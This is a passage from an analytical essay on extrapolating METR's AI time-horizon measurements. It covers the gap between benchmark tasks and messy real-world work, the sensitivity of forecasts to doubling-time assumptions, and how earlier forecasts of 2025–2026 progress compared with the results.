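after time t. In the example it grows by a factor of 2.8 each year. The horizon for messy tasks would reach a working month after about 62 months, compared with 31 months if the gap were constant. Benchmark progress would still bring real progress, so the empirical reading would be false in its strong form. But Mitchell's milder complaint, that benchmark performance rarely predicts real-world performance, would become truer every year.

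Strictly speaking, slower growth also contradicts the methodological reading, because the horizon for messy tasks eventually passes any given length. In practice, developers could run out of money and computing power for more of the same methods before that happens. In this example, a developer who could afford only three more years of growth would reach a horizon of 18 hours on messy tasks, and might reasonably look for a different approach.

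The methodological reading predicts a ceiling, but nobody can detect a ceiling from the growth that comes before it. In the table, the column with a ceiling matches the column with a constant gap for the whole first year. If models had already reached the ceiling, the empirical reading would also be true, since further benchmark gains would bring no improvement on messy tasks.

The growth rate matters much more than the size of the gap for a long-range forecast. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was about eight doublings short of a month. At the growth rate they assumed, those doublings would take 4.8 years. The forecast would be 0.6 years longer if the true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years longer if each doubling took twice as long.

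Growth rates are also hard to measure. METR's estimates for individual models have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. In the example, the horizons implied by a constant gap and by slower growth differ by a factor of 2.8 after one year, which is not much more than that uncertainty, and by a factor of eight after two years. Researchers could therefore probably tell the two possibilities apart with about two years of results on the same messy tasks. METR's study of maintainers covered a similar period, but it measured the difference in growth too imprecisely to rule out either one.

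### What forecasters conclude

Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend to estimate when AI would have a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to learn enough about a company to be useful. Their central estimate was mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster growth since 2024 continued.

The latest figures make the earlier date more likely. Going from 40 hours to 167 requires about 2.1 doublings. That would take until mid-2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or until early 2028 if the doubling time returned to seven months.

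Such a model might not be able to do a month of anyone's job. In a list of cautions published by METR, one of the paper's main authors thinks many readers draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated to fix. Most projects that last for months also involve collaboration, while every task in METR's set is self-contained. The author still thinks the long-run growth rate is sound and matters more than any one model's time horizon.

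The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, relies heavily on the same data. It called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Its model predicts when AI will be able to take over a leading lab's programming. The predicted date varies between 2028 and 2050 depending on a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last.

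Simple arithmetic shows why the answer is so sensitive. An AI that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so forecasters who expect such an AI also expect the doublings to speed up at some point. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, all the doublings together take

d / (1 − r)

months. With d = 4, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months if r is 0.9, after 80 months if r is 0.95, and after nearly 17 years if r is 0.98. If r is 1, it never does. Yet the first five doublings take 16.4 months when r is 0.9 and 18.1 months when r is 0.95. Measurements as noisy as METR's can hardly distinguish the two, although the final dates are more than three years apart.

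Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and developers can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. Faisal still reported a rate of tenfold a year in November, so the slowdown had not shown up by then.

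More skeptical forecasters expect the hardest steps to limit overall progress. METR similarly argues, in its comparison across domains, that the date of automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills that AI learns. Suppose a project takes a person 167 hours, with 150 spent on tidy tasks and 17 on messy ones. If AI did all the tidy work instantly and a person did the rest, the project would take 17 hours. That is about ten times faster, but further progress on tidy tasks would not reduce the time any more.

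This is a strong argument against forecasts that treat a month-long time horizon as the ability to do a month of any work. But a tenfold speedup would still be an enormous change, and the argument doesn't show how long people will have to do the remaining 17 hours. If the gap stays constant, they might have to do them for about two years after AI has mastered the rest. The limit would be permanent only if there were a ceiling. Current models do seem to leave some of the work to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

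### How earlier forecasts turned out

On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already seemed much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By November, the longest reported time horizon was a working week, at the top of the range Cotra had considered likely.

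Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding fairly compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had been faster than the historical rate, but without the large jumps those arguments implied. METR's estimates passed eight hours about six months later.

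Two cases are too few to show which way forecasters usually err. But the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra forecast more than that and was still too low. That is a good reason to distrust predictions that progress on tidy tasks is about to stall.

Both forecasts were about METR's tasks, so they are much weaker evidence about messy work. Forecasters may have learned from 2026 to expect longer time horizons, but they have no comparable record of forecasts about tasks as messy as writing a research paper, because nobody has tracked AI's progress on a fixed set of such tasks for several years.
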